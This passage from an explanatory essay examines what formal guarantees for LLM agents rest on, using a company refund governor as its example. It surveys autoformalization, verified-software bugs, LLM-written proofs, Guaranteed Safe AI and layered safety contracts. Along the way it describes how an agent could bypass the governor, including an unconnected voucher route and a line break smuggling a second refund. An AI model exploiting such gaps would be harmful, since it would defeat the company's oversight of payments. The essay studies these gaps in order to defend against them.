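The first means that at least one refund lacks approval, and the second that no refund has it. Hardly anyone would read the sentence the second way, but FOL-Proof accepts any reading that the grammar permits. The other five errors involved sentences like "some manager approves every refund", where both readings are natural and the reference formula was arguably too narrow. Clark and Katz cite an audit of earlier test sets in which up to 48% of the sentences had more than one legitimate reading. A match with the grammar therefore proves that a formula is a possible meaning of the sentence, but not that the sentence's author intended that meaning.

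The tradeoff for this reliability is that FOL-Proof often gives no verdict. When a program could answer a reasoning problem only after FOL-Proof had certified every sentence in it, all the answers were right, but the program answered only 25.5% of the problems on ProofWriter, 56.7% on PrOntoQA and 70.2% on RuleTaker. These collections use short, regular sentences. The grammar covers much less of ordinary English, and FOL-Proof's rules for turning parses into formulas handle only part of what the grammar can parse. Each new subject also needs its own settings, which Clark and Katz wrote with the help of an LLM. A company could probably use the method for rules written in a controlled language, but it would get no verdict on most sentences in a typical policy document.

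FOL-Proof also helped correct wrong formulas. When a small LLM simply tried again after a rejection, it found an acceptable formula in 4.8% of 500 cases. Describing the error raised this to 22.8%, and showing the LLM the grammar's closest readings raised it to 62.6%, though the LLM could then largely copy the answer.

### How far people disagree

Human experts also produce different formulas for the same text. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia, who had already worked together on turning legislation into code, separately encoded four sections of the country's Copyright Act. The sections permit limited use of protected works for research, criticism, parody and news reporting. According to *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), at most 10% of the assistants' terms matched exactly, and none of their rules did.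 When terms and rules with the same meaning also counted as matches, about half of the terms matched, but only 3% of the rules did.

In the second week, the three spent two hours agreeing on a common list of terms, then each encoded another three sections alone. The average similarity of their code rose from about 4% to 58%. Part of this increase is automatic, because people who copy terms from the same list will use the same names. The change of sections may also have affected the scores. The increase still supports fixing the vocabulary first, as the LLM systems do. Even with a shared list, the coders made different choices where the Act was vague or its syntax ambiguous.

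These figures probably exaggerate how often the coders would have decided a case differently. The experiment measured how similar their code was, and two programs can divide a rule into different parts but still give the same result for every use of a copyrighted work. Three people are also too few for a precise estimate. Still, the differences between the coders mean that a single expert's formula is not a safe reference for judging an LLM.

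Sources disagree about who can give an authoritative encoding of a law. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization* holds that every encoding is an interpretation and that only courts can give an authoritative one, and only for provisions that someone has disputed. The blog post *ICAIL 2021* argues that people apply laws all the time before any court has interpreted them. On this view, courts settle disagreements, and an interpretation that everyone agrees on is authoritative enough.

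The reply is right for most everyday rules, and a company can decide what it meant by its own voluntary policies. But the agreement has to include the people the rule affects. The officials who ran Australia's Robodebt scheme agreed on how to calculate debts, but many of the debts were still false.

Past decisions and expert-written test cases are a more practical reference. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that Mlang, a system that runs French tax rules, gives the expected result in all 476 usable test cases that the tax administration's lawyers wrote for 2018. Such tests cover only cases that someone thought of or that have already occurred. Most of the projects the paper surveys instead compared their rules with a government's own software or another calculator, and none had compared them with independent records of real outcomes under successive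 versions of a law.

### Why mathematics is easier

Translation can work well when the terms are exact, as they are in mathematics. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists all of these groups, which are the basic components of all finite symmetries. EMS Magazine (2026) puts the original proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in about 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, translated it into a formal language in 24 days. The work also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

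Translating a proof is laborious because mathematicians leave out steps they consider obvious. As Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains, the proof-checking program Lean needs every step, however trivial, as well as formal versions of all the earlier results the proof relies on. People had expected translating the proof of Fermat's theorem to take years, and Anthropic's agents finished it in September 2026.

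Spelling out every step also makes the translation easy to check. If an agent misunderstands a step, the proof usually fails there and the agent has to try again. The agent may also find a different argument, which is fine because any valid proof of the theorem will do. People therefore only have to confirm that the definitions and the final statement are right, and these are short compared with the proof. Scientific American calls the classification theorem "quite simple" but its proof gigantic.

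Mathematical definitions are also easier to translate, because mathematicians have already made them exact. A group, for example, is a set with an operation that satisfies three conditions, and every set with an operation either satisfies them or doesn't. New cases don't change this. According to EMS Magazine, mathematicians discovered new simple groups throughout the decades they worked on the proof, so for a long time they could not state the full theorem. But each discovery clearly met the existing definition of a simple group, whereas it is unclear whether a delivery robot counts as a "vehicle".

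Mathematical definitions can still be wrong. If an agent mistakenly defined "simple group" so that no group could satisfy it, the classification of finite simple groups would be trivially true, and Lean would accept the proof. Mathematicians would have a good chance of noticing, because they know many simple groups and can test the definition on them. Other theorems that use the definition would also stop making sense.

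A company's policy consists almost entirely of definitions and statements, which people have to check even in mathematics. It has no equivalent of a long proof that fails when something is wrong. If an LLM wrote "amount ≥ 50" instead of "amount > 50" in one rule out of a thousand, the error would come to light only when someone tested a refund of exactly $50.

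## What a guarantee for the whole system rests on

A wrong threshold is only one of the faults that can undo a guarantee. A solver's proof is about formulas. To get from there to "no refund that needs approval will ever go out without it", a company has to make five assumptions, and each can fail:

1. **The formula matches what the company meant.** The agent pays $30 twice for one order instead of $60 once. Each payment satisfies the formula, because the engineer took *amount* to mean a single payment while the company meant the total for the order.
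2. **The facts are true.** A manager who wants to approve the refund for order 1024 clicks on order 1042 by mistake. The database now contains an approval that nobody intended to give.
3. **Every action passes through the governor.** The agent can also issue vouchers through the marketing department's software, which nobody connected to the gateway. It sends the customer a voucher for $80.
4. **The governor's code is correct.** The program compares amounts as text. In alphabetical order "100" comes before "50", so the program treats $100 as the smaller amount and pays it without approval. A test with $80 would not reveal the fault.
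5. **The formula's vocabulary can express the harm.** A thief takes over a customer's account and has a $40 refund sent to his own card. No formula about *amount* and *approved* can distinguish this from any other $40 refund.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from universities and companies including Google and NVIDIA, relies on similar assumptions. It groups the governor, the policy and the operating system into a "trusted computing base", everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The language model is outside this base. The paper assumes nothing about the model's behaviour and treats it as a possible attacker, so the governor must handle any request the model could write. The paper also acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what people intended.

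Repairing one assumption can put more weight on another. The engineer can stop the split refund by counting what the company has already paid on the order:

$$(\text{paidSoFar} + \text{amount} > 50) \;\rightarrow\; \text{approved}$$

This rule, like any rule about earlier payments, depends on a complete history, because a missing entry could let a violation through. Customers can also split a purchase across two orders or two accounts. The company has to decide which of these cases count as one refund, and a stricter definition will delay more honest customers.

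### Adding up the chances of failure

If all five assumptions hold for a request, it can't lead to a refund that the company would have wanted to stop. Any such harm therefore involves at least one failed assumption. If $F_i$ is the failure of assumption $i$, then

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; P(F_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } F_5) \;\le\; P(F_1) + P(F_2) + P(F_3) + P(F_4) + P(F_5)$$

The failures don't have to be independent. If two of them happen together, the sum counts that case twice, which only makes the bound more cautious. The numbers in this table are invented:

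| Failure | Chance per request |
|---|---|
| The formula misses what the company meant | 0.100% |
| A fact is wrong | 0.050% |
| The action bypasses the governor | 0.010% |
| The governor's code is wrong | 0.001% |
| The vocabulary can't express the harm | 0.200% |
| Sum | 0.361% |

At 10,000 requests a day, the company should expect at most about 36 harmful refunds daily. If its engineers prove that the governor's code is correct, the bound falls to 0.360%, which prevents at most one harmful refund every ten days. Even with a perfect checker, the bound stays above 0.2% until the company addresses the harm that its vocabulary leaves out.

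The true rate may be well below the bound, because a failed assumption does damage only if the agent also makes a harmful request. A mistaken approval for order 1042 does no harm if nobody asks for that refund. A more obedient model therefore reduces the risk even with a governor in place. But simply multiplying the two probabilities would be wrong, because the same forged email may lead an employee to record a false approval and the agent to request the payment.

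Real numbers for such a table are hard to get. Measured error rates for translation are rates of wrong policies rather than wrong payments. To support the 0.001% figure, a company would need about 300,000 requests without a failure. Some failures also aren't random. Once a customer discovers that two $30 refunds go through, the chance of failure on that customer's next request is close to 100%.

### Where verified programs failed

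Software engineers have long relied on proofs with assumptions like these, and some have checked how well the assumptions held. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers, even if messages get lost or machines crash. The developers of all three (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) had proved their programs correct and had a computer check the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues still found 16 bugs:

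| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that the system carries out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An operating-system signal could cause the tool to accept an incorrect program |
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the verified program and the network or disk | 11 | A line break in a client's request could smuggle in a second command |
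| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

The last row is impressive because the researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol errors, which are common even in mature systems without proofs. The faults were in components at the boundary of what the proof covered, typically only a few hundred lines long. For example, Verdi's server assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived.

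A refund governor similarly depends on the code that turns the model's text into an order number and an amount. If that code handles line breaks badly, text in a "reason for refund" field could add a second refund that the governor doesn't check.

The study covered only three research prototypes, and it may have missed faults in other trusted parts because it concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications. Its findings do suggest where to test, since a toolkit that the researchers built mainly to test these edges detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Antithesis, which sells software testing, reaches a similar conclusion in *finding bugs in raft implementations* about programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi also uses. It argues that finished code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions, even if the design has been proved correct.

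The developers of seL4 state their assumptions openly. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory and decides what other programs may do. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as the specification requires, after about 20 person-years of work on the proof. The proof assumes that:

- the hardware works as its manual describes,
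- the kernel's start-up code and its small amount of hand-written assembly code are correct,
- the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and
- devices that can write directly to memory are either switched off or trustworthy.

The original proof also assumed a correct C compiler. The team later removed this assumption for some processors by proving that the machine code matches the C code. The proofs don't cover timing, so one program might still obtain another's secret data by measuring how long operations take. A company that ran its governor on seL4 would know fairly precisely what it still had to trust about the kernel, but the proof doesn't cover the company's rules for refunds.

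### Proofs become cheap

Twenty person-years is far too much work for most business software, but the work needed for proofs has since fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries, but Claude proved that the test program would exit normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

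According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks. The proof checker Rocq verified every proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines and reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

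The comparison with seL4 somewhat exaggerates the progress, because proving that a program doesn't crash is much easier than proving that it does everything its specification requires. But Claude also produced some proofs of the harder kind. For example, it wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of the language. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were known special cases. This test was needed because the proof doesn't show that the formal description matches the Python people actually use.

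The proofs about the libraries cover only programs with a single thread and a fixed memory budget, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. They don't cover misbehaving hardware or dynamic linking, in which a program loads parts of its code while it runs. Other bugs may remain in the libraries outside the tested entry points.

Some of these assumptions will probably disappear as proofs become easier to produce. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers everything a Linux process does while it runs one program on x86 processors. The proof is about machine code, so nobody has to trust a compiler.

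Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that an unreliable LLM can safely write the proofs, because the checker that rejects invalid ones is a small, verified program. He would prefer AI-written code with such a proof to handwritten code.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree that AI makes verification much cheaper, but argue that the bottleneck is now the specification and the model of the system. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but Anthropic's project supports their point. The 123 libraries came with a ready-made specification, because almost everyone wants programs not to crash, but a refund policy has no such default. In the invented sum, proofs can remove the 0.001% for the governor's code, and can reduce the 0.010% for bypasses if engineers prove that no other route to the payment system exists, but they would not change the three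 largest entries.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, would extend proofs from what an AI system does to the effects it has on the world. The proposed design has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which of the resulting situations are acceptable.
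- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof may concern a probability instead of a certainty. For a world model $W$, a specification $S$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, it could show that

$$P_W(\text{the outcome violates } S \mid \text{action}) \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose a customer asks the company for a $40 refund and also asks their bank to reverse the charge. If both agree, the customer gets the money twice. An ordinary governor checks only the refund request and lets it through. A world model that included banks could predict the double payment, and a specification could forbid any outcome in which a customer gets back more than they paid.

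The formula gives a probability within the model, and most criticism concerns the gap between the model and reality. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay from the same year, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, whereas the most serious threats from AI are physical. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a detailed model of the human body. Dickson argues that such systems are too complex to model, that nobody has the measurements to start from, and that advances in AI are unlikely to change this in time.

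One reply is that a model can be inexact if it allows a wide range of possible behaviour, because the proof then holds as long as the actual behaviour stays within that range. The specification for the simulated four-legged robot handled changes in slope this way. The system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a simple, safe controller when they no longer match.

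This reply is convincing for robots, power grids and other machines whose limits engineers know. It works poorly for the DNA sequence, because a range wide enough to be trustworthy would include a dangerous pathogen, so the verifier could approve almost nothing. A safe fallback also helps only if the mismatch shows up before the harm is done. Dickson's doubts about AI progress have turned out to be partly wrong, since proofs take far less work with AI, but the new proofs are about software, which is much easier to model exactly.

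Writing the world model is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help write it and people to check the result. But reviewers can miss errors in the translation of even a short refund policy, and a world model is much larger. If the AI left out an effect, the omission would not cause any proof to fail.

Critics also object that companies could deploy more capable systems without any proof. Supporters compare AI with aviation and nuclear power, where regulators already demand quantitative evidence of safety. This is a reasonable model for regulation, but it depends on governments making the same demands of AI.

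The British research agency ARIA funds work on this design through its Safeguarded AI programme, which started in 2024 with £59 million and Dalrymple as its director. The original plan combined mathematical tools for writing and checking world models, machine learning research to make AI systems use them, and trials in fields such as energy. By 2026 the programme had shifted its emphasis towards the tools, which seems sensible given how well general-purpose models now write proofs.

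### Predicting people as well as machines

Worden, who wants engineers to enclose neural networks in a component that they understand, argues that a world model of physics alone would miss much of the harm, because an AI system's actions also affect people, who then react. Suppose the refund agent pays every complaint under $50 without approval, and a customer mentions this on a popular forum. Thousands of people might then complain about a $49 order. Each payment would follow the rule, but a model of physics alone would not have predicted the complaints.

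Worden considers a model of social life a daunting research problem. Physical theories have fairly clear limits. Newton's mechanics, for example, applies at speeds far below the speed of light. Within those limits, a few assumptions explain a great deal of data, and the theory usually makes predictions. Theories in history, psychology and economics mostly lack these advantages. Worden also doubts that an AI system could reliably infer a user's state of mind, since people often misjudge what others think of them.

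Worden is more hopeful about a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio for a Bayesian world model. Such a model assigns probabilities to several theories of the world based on the evidence, and its answers are also probabilities. Social theories would produce wide ranges of possible outcomes, so a cautious guard would have to block more actions.

Worden's argument holds for any guard that must veto every harmful output, but many useful specifications require much less. The rule "no payment above $50 without approval" requires no theory of customers. A company can limit its guarantee to its own accounts, but the guarantee then leaves out harms such as the rush of $49 complaints. His argument therefore limits how much harm a guarantee can cover, but doesn't rule out guarantees.

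### A contract for each layer

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in a position paper that proposes a three-layer design, argue that no single guard can certify everything that makes an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents, bring water if needed and respect rest periods:

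| Layer | When it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes anything | Rejects a plan that enters a room during a rest period |
| Operational | Once sensors have reported the current situation | Blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | Continuously while the robot moves | Stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor |

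Each layer has a contract under which, if its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with at least a stated probability. The user layer guarantees that the plan respects the instructions and rules, and the operational layer assumes this. The operational layer guarantees that conditions are among those for which engineers certified the robot, and the functional layer assumes that. Lower layers also send reports back up, so if someone has rearranged the furniture in room 18, the upper layers get an updated map and can change the plan.

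If the three guarantees hold with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, the whole system is safe with a probability of at least

$$p_U + p_O + p_F - 2$$

This is the sum bound again, written in terms of success instead of failure. With invented values of 97%, 98% and 99%, it gives 94%. The paper prefers a more exact formula, which multiplies the probability for each layer given that the layers above it have succeeded:

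$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \times p_{O|U} \times p_{F|OU}$$

If these factors were also 97%, 98% and 99%, their product would be 94.1%. If the 98% estimate were four points too high, the true product would be about 90.3%.

Another bound in the paper is wrong. The paper adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together to the sum bound and presents the result as a lower limit on safety, but it is an upper limit. Suppose all three layers fail together 10% of the time and never fail otherwise. The system is then safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives 2.7 − 2 + 0.3, or 100%. The error doesn't affect the other formulas, but a company that used this one could certify a system as much safer than it is.

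Layers that share an LLM may well fail together. This makes a second checker less useful as a backup, but here each layer covers a danger that the others can't, so any single failure makes the system unsafe. If each layer's failure probability stays the same, failures that coincide therefore lower the chance that the system is unsafe. The sum of those probabilities is still a valid upper bound on that chance, but it overestimates the risk.

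The claim that three layers are necessary is weaker than it sounds, because the paper allows that a single component could do all three checks but counts it as having rebuilt the three stages internally. Still, some checks have to wait because they need facts that don't exist yet. A refund agent doesn't move, so it has little need for the functional layer. Checking the customer's request and then the current records covers most of its work.

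Bensalem and colleagues give two reasons why a guarantee for a whole system has to be probabilistic. The first, that LLMs are non-deterministic, isn't convincing, because a governor can block every unapproved refund whatever the model writes. The second, that sensors make errors and environments change, is a good reason in the case of robots and, to a lesser degree, refunds that depend on a database. They still prefer yes-or-no guarantees wherever people can achieve them.

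Nobody yet knows how to estimate the contracts' probabilities well. An agent's steps depend on one another, so standard statistics for independent samples don't apply. A new model or a lasting change in the environment requires new estimates. The design also covers only one agent. Bensalem and colleagues consider messages between agents the most important extension, because one agent's false statements can mislead another without containing any forbidden instruction.

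### Guards for harm that no formula describes

Some real harms are too hard to define. Suppose a kettle has burned a customer, and the agent drafts an apology that a court might read as an admission of fault. No list of banned words would separate that apology from a harmless one. Many of the style and common-sense rules that program code couldn't enforce for business agents are hard to define in the same way.

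A probabilistic guard can estimate the chance of harm instead. The guard is calibrated if its estimates match the actual frequencies, so that about 2% of the emails it rates at 2% turn out to be harmful. If a calibrated guard lets through only emails rated at 1% or less, then at most about 1% of the emails it lets through will be harmful. The company can set a lower limit where the damage would be greater. Like any statistical guarantee, this one requires someone to judge past cases, but not to define "admission of fault" in advance.

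Calibration alone is not enough. If 2% of all emails are harmful, a guard that gives every email a 2% chance of being harmful is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't separate harmful emails from harmless ones. A guard calibrated on past emails may also be miscalibrated on new ones. And if the agent can submit up to 20 drafts until one passes, the guard is more likely to have misjudged the draft that passes. The company should therefore test the guard together with the agent and limit the number of attempts.

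Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a guard should be more cautious when it is unsure which theory is right. Suppose it considers three theories of how courts treat apologies:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Courts ignore apologies | 90% | 0.1% |
| Courts sometimes consider them | 8% | 0.5% |
| Courts treat them as admissions | 2% | 20% |

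The average chance of harm is 0.53%, so a guard with a limit of 1% would send the email. A cautious guard instead uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. If the 2% theory counts as plausible, the estimated chance of harm is 20% and the guard blocks the email. This protects the company if the average is wrong, but a guard that includes every unlikely theory will block many harmless emails.

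A formula is still the better choice for the $50 limit, where the company can state exactly what it wants. The probabilistic guard can then catch some of the harm that the formula's vocabulary can't express, such as the refund to the thief's card. If it catches three quarters of this harm, that entry in the invented sum falls from 0.200% to 0.050%, and the total falls from 0.361% to 0.211%. This reduction is 150 times as large as the one from proving the governor's code correct. If the guard flags one request in a hundred, employees will have 100 refunds a day to review, of which at most about 15 would have been harmful.
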